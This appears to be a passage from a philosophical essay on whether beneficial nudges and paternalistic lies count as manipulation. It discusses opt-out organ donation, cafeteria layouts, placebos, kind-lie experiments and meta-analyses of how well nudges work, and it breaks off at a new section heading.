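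Registering as a donor also doesn't always lead to a donation, and the evidence that opt-out rules produce more organs has become weaker. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time, and concluded that donation and transplantation rates are higher under opt-out, though the default is one factor among many. Dallacker and colleagues reply that the studies over time did not account for rates that were already changing for other reasons. They followed five countries that switched (Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales) and found that the odds of donation grew by about 2.7% a year under either rule, with no extra rise after the switch. Only these five of the 39 opt-out countries had usable data, so the result may not hold everywhere.

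Güntürkün and colleagues compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept an opt-in rule. Switching raised the number of deceased donors by 1.21 per million people, or 7%, which could easily be chance. It lowered the number of living donors by 4.59 per million, or 29%, apparently in part because people came to believe that there were already enough organs. The effect on deceased donors varied widely, from a rise of 4.92 per million in Wales to a fall of 3.25 in England, which switched early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The estimate also evidently depends on which countries and years are included. *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (2024), an earlier draft, used a different set of countries, stopped at 2019, and found a statistically significant 18% rise in deceased donors.

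Felder and Abbasi are more favourable to opt-out, at least for deceased donors. Across 26 countries, those with opt-out had more transplants from deceased donors (56.3 per million people against 49.4) and fewer from living donors (6.1 against 12.9), so the totals were almost identical. But only one country changed its rule during the period, so the study mostly compares different countries. The opt-out countries were also more often Catholic, and Catholic countries tend to have more deceased donors anyway.

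Relatives are part of the reason why 98% consent does not lead to a large increase in organ donations. In all six countries Güntürkün and colleagues studied, families could override presumed consent when the rule was introduced. A family learns very little about what the dead person wanted from a register that shows only that the person did not opt out.

The organ donation default is an odd example of the beneficial manipulation that Carroll and colleagues had in mind, because it steers potential donors but benefits patients on a waiting list. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, class it with nudges that benefit others, such as painted footsteps leading to recycling bins. The default leaves the potential donor better off only if they wanted to donate and had not got round to saying so. Testing whether a nudge benefits its target is therefore of little use for judging the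 most famous default, whether or not that default manipulates anyone.

### If some influence is unavoidable, is deliberate influence innocent?

Defenders of nudging rely heavily on the point that no layout is neutral. If a cafeteria manager refuses to use what she knows about how diners choose, they will still take the first acceptable dish, just a different one. Schmidt and Engelen add that removing a nudge does not make anyone more rational, because the same habits will affect choices under whatever layout replaces it. The replacement is often deliberate too, since companies have designed much of what people see in shops and online.

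Nudges are also easy to avoid. A diner can walk past the apples, and a citizen can fill in a form to opt out. *Nudgeability* (2021), a review of when nudges work, found that they are generally ineffective when they conflict with people's goals and strongest when people are in doubt. People also influence one another all day without giving reasons, through means such as tone of voice and body language. If all of that counts as manipulation, anyone who objects to nudges as manipulative must also object to most of social life. Sunstein goes further in *Misconceptions about nudges* (2018), arguing that nudges always respect people's agency and are generally transparent.

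Together these arguments make a strong defence, but each has a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers the claim that influence is unavoidable with an example. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was unavoidable, but Jones could have avoided that bump, and the crowd does not excuse it. Similarly, the fact that any layout will influence people does not by itself make it acceptable to choose a layout for its influence.

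Jones is a villain, unlike a cafeteria manager who promotes fruit. The two cases would be more alike if Jones had used the crush of people to push a hesitating friend onto the train to the friend's own interview. The friend would benefit, but Jones should probably have asked him first. Another difference favors the manager. Jones could have done nothing, but she has to put the food in some order. Once she knows that people take what comes first, even using a random order is a decision to leave what they eat to chance.

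The unavoidability argument therefore still has some force for the ordering of options. It is much weaker for framing, because the surgeon can give both numbers. It is also weak for organ donation, because a government could ask everybody to answer yes or no when they renew a driving licence. Reminders and published tax statistics hardly need the argument, and it does not cover them because nobody is forced to send reminders or publish the statistics.

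The ease of opting out is a poor defence of defaults in particular, because defaults work through inertia, which keeps people from opting out even when it is easy. Schmidt and Engelen note that a cafeteria nudge would count as a success if it raised apple consumption by 10%, and they take this as a sign that most diners can resist it. But a 10% rise shows only that most diners are unmoved, not that those who took an apple could easily have done otherwise. Ordinary life is full of influence that nobody minds, but also of guilt trips, so these everyday examples show at most that influence without reasons is not always manipulation.

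### Can a nudged person still reason well?

Critics often say that nudging undermines people's control over their own choices, and Parmer sets out this worry in steps. People guide their own actions only if they are unified agents, with a settled view of what to do. They are unified only if they reason well. So if a nudge stops people reasoning well, it takes away some of their self-guidance, which is one part of autonomy. Parmer accepts these steps but denies that a nudge has to stop anyone reasoning well.

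The argument depends on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that use only some of the relevant considerations. Examples include satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough, and doing nothing when you lack the information to make an informed choice, which may be why many people keep defaults. Thaler and Sunstein tend to treat such habits as foolish. Parmer replies that nobody has the time or memory to weigh everything relevant to a choice, and that a rule people cannot follow is not a good rule for them. If an expert set the default as a recommendation, keeping it can be wiser than relying on one's own poor information.

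Good reasoning also needs flexibility. It is usually sensible to believe an expert on smoking, but not after learning that a tobacco company pays the expert. A nudged person can be flexible in the same way. A diner may think there are probably much better dishes further along and keep looking. Or the diner may come to suspect that the Wellness Guru mainly wants profits, and stop treating a dish's position as a reason to take it.

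Parmer knew of no direct tests of whether such thoughts really interrupt the habit. The review *Nudgeability* found, encouragingly, that nudges tend to fail when they go against people's existing goals, but also that they work equally well when people know about them. This may be because people mostly do not mind the nudges, or because knowing about them does not help people resist.

Some nudges fail even on this generous view. Candidates listed first on a ballot often gain a small advantage. If this is because some voters simply pick the first name, those voters are following a rule they would reject on reflection, since they do not think being listed first is a reason to elect anyone. Parmer holds that this would be a bad rule for them even if the best candidates were listed first. Designers should therefore use only heuristics that suit the situation, that draw on people's own view of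 their reasons, and that people can override when they see a reason to.

But Parmer concedes that a nudge can meet all these conditions and still manipulate people. Suppose a grocer puts the snacks with the highest profit margins by the entrance and the less profitable ones by the tills. The high-margin snacks are worse and cost about the same. Many shoppers reasonably take the first snack that will do, though they could have looked further if they had seen a reason to. The grocer has relied on their good reasoning to sell them the worse snack. Parmer regards this as a particularly pernicious kind of manipulation because it works better when shoppers act on motives that are truly their own.

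The concession means that a nudge can use a sensible rule of thumb and still be manipulative. But the example includes a bad result, and it leaves open whether a grocer whose most profitable snack is also the best one in the shop would be manipulating shoppers. The shoppers would reason in the same way and the grocer would have the same plan, so if the first grocer's method was manipulative, it is hard to see why the second grocer's would not be.

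### Should shops and governments meet the same standard?

The grocer and the Wellness Guru rely on the same habit, so it would be odd to judge shops by one standard and public bodies by another. Some people judge governments more harshly because governments have more power, and because shoppers expect salesmanship and can go elsewhere. But half expecting a trick does not stop it from being one, and customers can only avoid a nudge if they notice it and can find a shop that does not use it. Other people judge companies more harshly because a public canteen is at least trying to do its customers good. That is a reason to think better of the canteen, but it does not show that its method is different.

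Schmidt and Engelen argue that public nudges can be more open to democratic control than commercial ones, and that governments could use them to offset the nudges supermarkets and fast-food chains already use. They claim only that such control is possible, and they mention worries that the part-privatisation of Britain's nudge unit has left a gap in accountability. Offsetting a commercial nudge also still leaves people being nudged. If a rule makes supermarkets replace the sweets at eye level with fruit, shoppers may well be healthier and one attempt to exploit them will be gone, but they will still be picking what is at eye level.

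### What do people think of open and hidden nudges?

Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, tested whether people prefer nudges that work on conscious decisions to nudges that work below awareness. Petrescu and colleagues (2016), in *Public Acceptability in the UK and USA of Nudging to Reduce Obesity*, report that people do, but criticize the test for having two groups and no control group. People may have liked the mention of conscious processes, disliked the mention of subconscious ones, or both.

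Later surveys mostly use "System 1" for fast, automatic thinking and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking. In two representative American samples, Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, found support for most nudges. But people liked System 1 nudges, such as defaults and the ordering of options, less than System 2 nudges, such as reminders and education, and thought them a greater threat to autonomy. Both samples opposed an opt-out default for organ donation. But *Customer support for nudge strategies to promote fruit and vegetable intake* notes that Jung and Mellers found high support for placing salads closer to school pupils than less healthy food. *Who accepts nudges?* (2021) reports a similar split: people clearly accepted rearranging items, but no majority accepted a default. People evidently do not object to nudges just because they are automatic.

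In *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)*, Sunstein (2016) found in a nationally representative American survey that most people preferred System 2 nudges, which encourage deliberation, in important contexts. But many of them switched when told to assume that the System 1 nudge was significantly more effective. Some of them may have thought the hidden method was worse but still worth using.

The aim of a nudge also matters. Sunstein's *Which Nudges Do People Like?* (2016) reports that majorities of Americans supported 22 realistic nudges and disapproved of 12 hypothetical ones. Seven of the 12 were defaults, but the other five were education campaigns or disclosure requirements, so people rejected even nudges with open methods when they disliked the purpose. Research Live's *BE bites* reports that 80% of Americans approved of automatic enrolment in a retirement plan, while 73% disapproved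 of a default that would send $50 of a person's tax return to the Red Cross, although both defaults work in the same way.

Telling people about a nudge seems to help. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* (2023), a study of climate-friendly grocery shopping, telling shoppers that their cart was pre-packed by default substantially affected whether they accepted it.

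### Which kinds of nudge manipulate people?

Reminders and fair information do not manipulate anyone. True statements about what other people do don't manipulate people either when other people's behaviour is relevant to the choice, but they become doubtful when their main effect is to make people feel watched. One-sided framing is the hardest to defend, because it relies on people's reaction to the wording and the writer could easily avoid it.

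Whether the order of options manipulates people depends on what they are choosing. Putting fruit first in a cafeteria is mild manipulation at most, because taking the first decent dish is a sensible way to choose lunch and the manager has to put something first. She could also put up a sign explaining why the fruit is there, and the evidence on disclosure suggests that the nudge would still work. A party that arranged the ballot to put its own candidates first would have no such excuse, since voters do not regard a candidate's place on the ballot as a reason to vote for them.

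A default can manipulate some people and not others. Where adults are organ donors unless they object, some of those who never object want to donate, some take the rule as official advice, and some do not care enough to fill in a form. None of them has much to complain about. Others would object if they thought about it, but have never heard of the rule or keep putting off the form. A letter to every adult, with the form enclosed, would reach many of these people. A government that could send the letter, but doesn't because it would rather they stayed silent, is manipulating them.

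## Is deceiving people for their own good a way of helping them?

Deception is a harder case for the benefit test than any nudge, because the method is plainly objectionable while the benefit can be large and close to certain. Many nudges can be excused because they are unavoidable and easy to ignore. A cafeteria manager has to put something first, and a diner can walk past the fruit. But a doctor does not have to tell a dying patient that she will recover, and the patient cannot opt out of a belief that she does not know is false. A lie can also do much more good than putting fruit first. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* discusses a husband who is afraid that his wife will try to kill herself. He tells her that they have no sleeping pills at home, although they do. If she believes him, the lie may save her life.

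### Which kind lies are paternalistic?

Stokke calls a lie altruistic if the liar tells it to benefit somebody else. The standard example is lying to a murderer at the door who asks where his intended victim is. A paternalistic lie is an altruistic lie that aims to benefit the person who hears it, and on most accounts it also interferes with that person's autonomy. The husband's lie is paternalistic, but the lie to the murderer isn't, because it aims to protect the victim. Only paternalistic lies can be beneficial manipulation, which has to leave its own target better off.

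Stokke doubts that all lies told for someone's own good are manipulative. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that she will almost certainly go blind unless she sleeps and exercises more, when the risk is tiny. The doctor is using the lie to steer the patient's behavior, and Stokke counts this as manipulation. But suppose the police tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a car crash, when he died in pain. They are trying to spare her and don't want her to do anything in particular. Some people would say that the police deceive her without manipulating her.

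### The frightening prognosis

In another of Stokke's cases, a doctor lies to a patient about her condition because the full truth would probably make her severely depressed. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, note that some doctors do misrepresent prognoses to comfort patients in their final weeks. The patient gains some time without dread, but she believes that she is less ill than she is, or has longer to live than she does. A doctor can produce the same belief without lying, by discussing only the next round of treatment and letting her assume that it might cure her.

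Stokke suggests that a lie like this does not seem to influence the patient's choices, which would group it with the lie to the widow. That may be right for someone in her last days who has already made her arrangements. But a patient who thinks she has five years may put off seeing an estranged brother, or agree to an operation that takes up most of the time she has left. The doctor may not have intended any of this. Stokke accepts that the lie could still interfere with her autonomy in the broader sense of control over her own life.

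The patient often dies before she could learn of the deception and approve of it. If she did find out, she might be grateful for the calm weeks or furious about the brother, and the doctor is in a poor position to guess which. The doctor could have asked her, before the test results came back, how much she wanted to know. If she had said she didn't want to hear any numbers, the doctor could have respected her decision by giving her none, without deceiving her.

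### Does a placebo need the lie?

A doctor who gives a patient a sugar pill and calls it medicine creates a false belief about what is in the pill, but the patient gains relief. *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey which found that few American internists and rheumatologists secretly give inert pills or injections. It also found that about half prescribe drugs purely as placebos, thinking that the drugs have no specific effect on the patient's condition.

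A placebo may improve only how the patient feels. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes a trial in which 46 people with asthma received a real inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture or nothing. They reported 50% relief with the drug, 45% with the placebo inhaler, 46% with the sham acupuncture and 21% with nothing. But their measured lung function improved by about 20% with the drug and by 7.5% in each of the other three conditions. A deceived patient could therefore feel much better while breathing hardly any better, and might not seek a treatment that works. She would be unlikely to approve if she found out. A patient whose stomach cramps had stopped after a placebo might well not mind the deception, though he might also wonder whether his other prescriptions were real.

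For a long time the usual defence of deceptive placebos was that they only work if the patient does not know they are placebos. Kaptchuk and colleagues tested this on 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a condition that causes abdominal pain and has few good treatments. They randomly assigned 37 to take pills from a bottle labelled "placebo pills". A clinician had told them that the pills were inert, but that placebos had produced "mind-body self-healing processes" in clinical tests. The other 43 got no pills but spent the same amount of time with clinicians. After three weeks, 59% of the people taking placebos reported adequate relief, against 35% of the others.

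The trial was small, and participants knew which group they were in. They had answered advertisements for a "mind-body" study, so they may have been unusually ready to believe in the pills. Many more trials have followed, and *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 of them, with 4,648 participants. Fendel and colleagues conclude that openly labelled placebos work for both patients and healthy people, particularly on self-reported outcomes. The effect did not depend on how strongly the researchers promoted the placebo, which is some reassurance that the benefit doesn't require overselling the pills in place of lying about them.

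Half of these trials lasted a week or less. Stefan Schmidt, one of the researchers, says in a press release from Universitätsklinikum Freiburg (2025) that long-term effects and effects on objective measures of health still need study. *Justice for Placebo* describes an encouraging longer trial of 131 patients in treatment for opioid addiction, some of whom openly received a placebo alongside their methadone for 12 weeks. Those given the placebo were more likely to stay in treatment and reported better sleep, although their methadone doses were no lower.

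Fendel and colleagues compared open placebos with no treatment, usual treatment and similar controls rather than with deceptive placebos, so their results do not show how much a lie would add. Ballou, Kaptchuk and colleagues (2017), in *Open-label versus double-blind placebo treatment in irritable bowel syndrome*, set out a trial that comes closer to measuring this. But patients in a double-blind trial know that their pill may be a placebo, while a patient whose doctor simply lies does not. The evidence does show that patients can get at least some of the benefit without being deceived. If they could get all of it that way, the lie would gain them nothing, yet a benefit test that compared the lie with giving no pill would still count the lie as help.

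### The teacher who hides her doubts

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes a teacher who gets students interested in an academic field by ignoring problems that might deter a beginner and by feigning "a kind of uncritical enthusiasm". The students gain an interest they might otherwise never have developed. They also come to believe that their teacher has no serious doubts about the field, and perhaps that the field is in better shape than it is. The teacher cannot explain this at the start, because doing so would put them off.

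Greenspan considers the suggestion that manipulation is justified only if the person would endorse the means as well as the end, and she thinks the motivated class would endorse both. That is plausible for a student who took one course and enjoyed it, but less so for one who gave up another career for the subject and met the problems three years into a doctorate.

The teacher has another defence, which does not depend on how things turn out. Greenspan thinks people sometimes give others a role that allows for some manipulation. We expect teachers to motivate us and friends to cheer us up, and we do not expect either to present a balanced case every time. This seems right about a first lecture. But if a student asks the teacher in private whether the field has a future, she wants an honest opinion, and the role no longer permits a performance. Stokke mentions a different teacher, who tells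 a student she has good philosophical abilities while believing they are poor. That lie may make her work harder, but it also misleads her about something she needs to know before she decides what to do with her life.

### Can someone manipulate with a sound argument?

Greenspan's teacher feigns an emotion, but a person can leave out the problems without feigning anything. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that she thinks would mislead Bob into rejecting her position, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant.

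Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a conclusion, and sincerely believes that it is true and justified. The persuader also knows of true evidence that the listener might count against the conclusion, and leaves this evidence out for fear that it will mislead. Finally, the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The last condition excludes many ordinary cases. Jurors know that courts keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesperson will give only one side. Someone with two minutes to speak can also start with the strongest points without manipulating anybody.

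Whether Anna's conclusion is true is disputed, so a pension is a clearer example. Suppose an employer explains a good plan to the workers accurately and recommends it for sound reasons. The employer knows that the fund lost money last year. The loss is very weak evidence of how the fund will do over forty years, but the employer suspects that it would scare people off, and so does not mention it. The workers join and are better off. Nobody has told them anything false, and the conclusion they reached is correct. A worker who later learned about the loss could still complain that the employer had decided what the workers would be allowed to consider.

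Breakey's explanation is that people who argue for something usually present themselves as giving a full and frank case, and that the omission works only if the listener does not know about it. The workers do seem to hold a false belief, that they have heard everything important, but it is about the employer's candour and not about pensions. So a charge of manipulation does not require a false statement, a false conclusion or any harm to the person, and calling something an explanation does not guarantee that it is innocent.

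### How do people judge kind lies?

Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical*, point out that earlier experiments on deception had studied only selfish lies, so the results may have reflected what people think of selfishness rather than of lying. In their 2015 paper, they used a game in which lying was generous. A "sender" saw the result of a coin flip and reported it to a "receiver", who then had to name the result without knowing the payoffs. A correct answer earned the sender $2 and the receiver nothing, while a wrong answer earned the sender $1.75 and the receiver $1. A sender who lied was therefore giving up 25 cents to get the receiver a dollar.

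The participants, all receivers, learned the payoffs and whether the sender had lied. They could then keep a dollar or pass it to the same sender. A passed dollar would triple, and the sender could split the three dollars with them or keep it all. Of 121 participants, 56% trusted a sender who had lied to them with the dollar, and 32% trusted one who had been honest. Gratitude does not explain this, because 257 people who had only learned how a sender treated somebody else showed the same pattern (39% and 21%).

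But the honest senders in these studies were also the selfish ones. A later study with 974 participants separated honesty from selfishness by adding senders for whom honesty was generous and lying was selfish. Participants rewarded generosity, with 69% trusting the generous senders and 25% trusting the selfish ones. Whether the sender had lied made no significant difference to their trust.

Lying did reduce trust when participants had to rely on what the sender told them. In the last study, 457 people learned that a partner had told either four kind lies or four unkind truths. Some then played the money game, and again they trusted the liar more: 57% trusted the liar and 40% trusted the honest partner. The others received a message from the partner about whether a jar held an odd or an even amount of money, and could either rely on it or pay 50 cents to check. The liar's message was relied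 on by 37%, and the honest partner's by 57%. A patient's dependence on a doctor is much more like the jar task than the money game.

The lie in these games clearly helped, since a dollar is better than nothing. Outside such games, liars usually have to guess whether a lie will help. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies with 2,260 people that tested whether this uncertainty changes how people react. The paper uses "paternalistic" more narrowly than Stokke does, only for well-meant lies that rest on an assumption about what is best for the other person. Lupoli's 2018 dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, reprints the paper and gives the details.

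In one study, the sender's message determined whether the receiver would probably enter a lottery for $10 today or for $30 in three months. People in a pilot study had valued these about equally, and the sender gained nothing either way. The 534 participants rated the sender's moral character on a scale from 1 to 7. Senders who lied scored 3.67, and those who told the truth scored 5.40. When the lie instead got people two tickets for a lottery rather than one, liars scored 4.70 and truth-tellers 4.50, not a significant difference. People who were lied to in the choice between $10 and $30 tended to doubt that the sender meant well, to think that the sender had misjudged what they wanted, and to feel that the sender had violated their autonomy. People who got an extra ticket through a lie did not feel that their autonomy had been violated.

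Before another study, Lupoli and colleagues asked 223 people which of the two payments they would prefer. Those who later got their payment through a lie were less satisfied with it than those who got it through the truth (4.65 against 5.49 out of 7), and this was just as true of people who got the one they had wanted. This is a problem for the own-judgement test, because people's dislike of a method can lower their opinion of what it got them. Explaining the lie afterwards helps only a little. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* reports that saying "I only meant to help" did not improve the liar's moral standing.

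These results give the benefit test some support, because people seem willing to forgive a lie completely when its benefit is beyond doubt. But the lies were about coin flips, the gains were small sums of money, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone had been manipulated. Participants also recognised that the lies they approved of were deceptive. In the study with the jar, they rated the kind liars 5.81 out of 7 for deceptiveness and the honest partners 1.75.

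### When the person cannot weigh reasons

Deceiving people for their own good is easiest to defend when the stakes are very high and honesty would not work. Stokke cites the philosopher Thomas Hill, who thinks that people have a right to make their own decisions about matters that deeply affect their lives, but that this right can give way when necessary to "avert a major disaster". The husband with the sleeping pills probably meets that standard. Hill's own example is someone who conceals information to stop her roommate from calling an ex-boyfriend, which does not meet it unless the reunion really would be a disaster. If the wife recovers and is glad that her husband lied, he would have been right to lie, but it would still have been deception.

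Dementia raises a different problem, because the person may never be able to look back. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia asks every afternoon when her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home. If her carer tells her that he is dead, she hears it as news and grieves, and by the next day she has forgotten and asks again. If the carer says that he is still at work, she settles down and has an afternoon without grief. The carer has confirmed a false belief she already had and added a new one about where he is.

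The usual objection to lying is that it deprives people of information they could use to decide for themselves. Here the truth is of little use to her, since she cannot remember it long enough to plan, mourn or come to terms with anything. Stokke quotes Simon Clarke's definition of paternalism, which includes choosing for someone who "is unable to choose for himself", and the carer is making that kind of choice. The carer does not seem to be manipulating her, because the lie is not meant to get her to do anything and does not displace any reasoning she could have done about her husband's death. The carer might do better still by asking her what her husband was like, which can comfort her without a new lie.

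This defence has limits. Someone who cannot remember that her husband is dead may still be able to say whether she wants a bath. If the carer tells her that her husband wants her to have one before he gets home, the carer is manipulating her, even if she needs the bath, because he or she is using her false belief to get around a refusal she is able to make. A person's wishes still count when she can no longer express them. Stokke also quotes a definition by Danny Scoccia, which gives the example of doctors who transfuse blood into an unconscious Jehovah's Witness to save his life. He cannot choose, but they have a good idea of what he would have chosen. Similarly, if the woman with dementia had told her family years ago that she never wanted anyone to lie to her, however confused she became, the carer would have a reason to tell her the truth, but would have to weigh it against making her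 grieve every afternoon.

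## How can we tell whether a nudge left someone better off?

Someone who defends a nudge or a kind lie by its benefits has to show that it changed what people did and that the change made their lives better. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether nudges change behaviour, but they have done much less to find out whether the people nudged were better off.

### How much do nudges change behaviour?

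*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found that nudges shifted behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much people vary. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of this size puts the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of people who got no nudge.

Publication bias may have inflated this average. Researchers are more likely to write up a nudge that worked, and journals are more likely to publish it, so failures are underreported. Mertens and colleagues found moderate publication bias but kept 0.43 as their main result. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for the bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* by averaging over several models of how it might work, and the effect fell to 0.04. It was 0.11 when they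 used only the most precise result from each study. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the same data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

Maier and colleagues found that, for all nudges together, an average effect of zero fitted the data about as well as an average above zero, so the data gave no clear evidence for or against an effect. The evidence against an effect was much clearer for nudges that supply information and for a group that includes reminders. It was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, where they estimated an effect of 0.12, or 0.23 from the most precise results. So the nudges that raise the least worry about manipulation may also be the weakest. Szaszi and colleagues see no reason to expect large and consistent effects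 from most nudges, but they name defaults as an exception.

The corrections assume, perhaps wrongly, that the true effects of nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the main models on both sides of this reanalysis share this assumption. If the curve centres on zero, about half of all nudges should backfire, yet 91% of the results in the data are positive. Under these models, the gap implies that researchers obtained many negative results and never published them. That may be true, but the same data would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Using a method that makes no assumption about negative effects, Replication Index puts the average positive result at 0.37, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.60. This figure is flattering because it leaves out the nudges that backfired,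 and it would not tell an employer what to expect from a new nudge.

Government trials are a better guide than academic ones to how much nudges change behaviour. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", which test nudges for public bodies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised take-up of whatever the agency was promoting by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. At the lower rate, a government that nudges 1,000 people can expect about 14 of them to do something they would not otherwise have done. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication in the journals, which the small size of many academic trials made worse.

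Even the government figure may be slightly high, because a complete list of trials does not stop researchers from choosing which outcomes to emphasise within each trial. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found suggestive but inconclusive signs that the units had under-reported results that went in the wrong direction. They also compared 32 reports from one of the units with the plans its staff had published beforehand. In 28 cases the plan did not specify a sample size, so staff could have kept collecting data until a result looked good.

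Larger reviews have not settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, in which the average effect fell from 0.27 to 0.004 after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found an average effect of 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after, but it included financial incentives and training as well as nudges. It seems that a typical nudge has a small effect and that a few have large ones.

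None of these figures measures benefit. An effect size, like a divergence measure, shows how much behaviour changed. The largest effect in the data Mertens and colleagues used was 3.08, which Replication Index traces to a cafeteria experiment in which customers ate more on days when the staff served larger portions. The number is so high partly because many customers cleared their plates, which left little variation in how much of the main dish they ate. For calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. A bigger portion may not be a nudge at all, but the result raises the average effect of nudging, and few people would say that getting diners to overeat did them good. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) argues more generally that such averages often mean nothing, because they combine results that nobody can sensibly compare.

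### Do automatic pensions make people richer?

Benefit is easier to judge with pension defaults, because most people want some income in old age and researchers can count the money. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. The plan included 86% of the employees hired under the new rule, compared with 49% of those hired the year before.

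One company set the default pension contribution at 3% of pay and put the money into a low-risk money-market fund. Many new employees kept both settings, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Someone who would otherwise have joined at 6% and invested in shares could end up with a smaller pension because of the default. Enrolment can rise even when some employees lose out in this way, and we cannot identify those employees from the average.

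Automatic enrolment also adds less to people's savings than the jump in membership suggests. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined nine American plans, accounting for workers who change jobs and often withdraw their pension money when they leave. They estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by 0.6% of income in the long run, or $300 a year for someone who earns $50,000.

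Workers might also borrow to make up for the pay that goes into the pension. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Borrowing to Save?*, studied this among civilian employees of the US Army, which began enrolling new staff automatically. Four years after hiring, the default had raised total contributions by 4.1% of a year's salary, with no significant rise in debts other than car loans and first mortgages. Borrowing did rise in Britain, where the government extended automatic enrolment to small employers in stages. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, found that each extra month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average worker's pension savings and £7 to unsecured debts such as overdrafts. Most of the saving remains after subtracting the debt. But a worker who pays overdraft interest to fund a pension may well end up worse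 off, and the workers who borrow probably have little money to spare.

### What would people pay for a nudge?

Counting money leaves out the trouble a nudge causes, such as the effort of changing a habit or the discomfort of feeling watched. Economists have tried to include this trouble by finding out what people would pay to receive a nudge or to avoid it. Someone who would pay $5 to receive a nudge presumably expects it to leave them better off overall, and the reverse holds for someone who would pay to avoid it.

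Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied whether people were better off receiving home energy reports, the letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. They offered customers of a gas utility in New York State, who had already received some reports, a series of choices between further reports and sums of money. Many customers valued the reports, but a sizeable minority valued them at nothing or preferred not to receive them. The reports still produced an overall gain, but an evaluation that counted only the energy saved would have overstated it by a factor of five. Allcott and Kessler also calculated that sending the reports only to households likely to benefit would more than double the gain, which also suggests that many households were worse off despite the average gain.

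This improves on measuring energy use alone, because households that hate the letters can say so. But it still relies on the household's judgement, and people who misjudge their own interests often enough to need a nudge may also misjudge what the nudge is worth. These customers also gave their answers after receiving the reports, which may have changed how much they cared about saving energy. Asking them beforehand might have produced different prices.

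### Whose judgement should count?

Thaler and Sunstein's own-judgement test raises the same problem about timing. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) interprets the test as a question about what the person would say after the nudge if they had unlimited time to think, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought. Nobody can put a real person in that position, so the choice architect has to work out what the person would say, and must first decide which habits of thought are irrational.

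Pettigrew gives the example of a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and would pay £200 if nudged. The extra £60 would bring more happiness in retirement than it does now, because the worker will be poorer then. But the worker cares much less about the distant future than about the present. If that is a mistake, the idealised worker would not make it and would approve of the nudge. If it is reasonable, the idealised worker would still want the £60 now. Economists and philosophers disagree about which it is, so they can disagree about whether the nudge did any good even if they agree on every fact about the worker's finances. Pettigrew thinks the architect should nearly always use the worker's own view of what is rational.

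The wording of the question also matters, because a worker who wants to make her own mistakes might be glad of the bigger pension and still resent the nudge. Pettigrew would therefore ask whether she is glad that someone nudged her, not only whether she is glad of the result. This question protects people who dislike being steered, but it makes their opinion of the method part of the test, as happened with the workers who resented the employer's false deadline.

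Sunstein thinks the test works well in most real cases, which he sorts into three classes. In the first, people already know what they want. Meredith wants to lose some weight, and when restaurants start printing calorie counts on their menus, she sometimes picks a lighter dish and is glad of the information. Edna, who had long meant to join her university's pension plan, also belongs in this class. In the second, people struggle to control themselves and know it. Ted wants to stop smoking but fails until the government puts pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. He can't bear to look at them, so he quits, and he is glad he did.

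In the third class, the nudge itself creates or changes the preference. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health insurance plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch, but she would have felt the same about an expensive plan with better cover if her employer had enrolled her in that one instead. Her case resembles that of Thomas, who would have accepted either piece of advice about his operation. Sunstein suggests that her employer could choose between the plans by finding out which one well-informed people pick when they choose for themselves.

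### Is there a true preference underneath?

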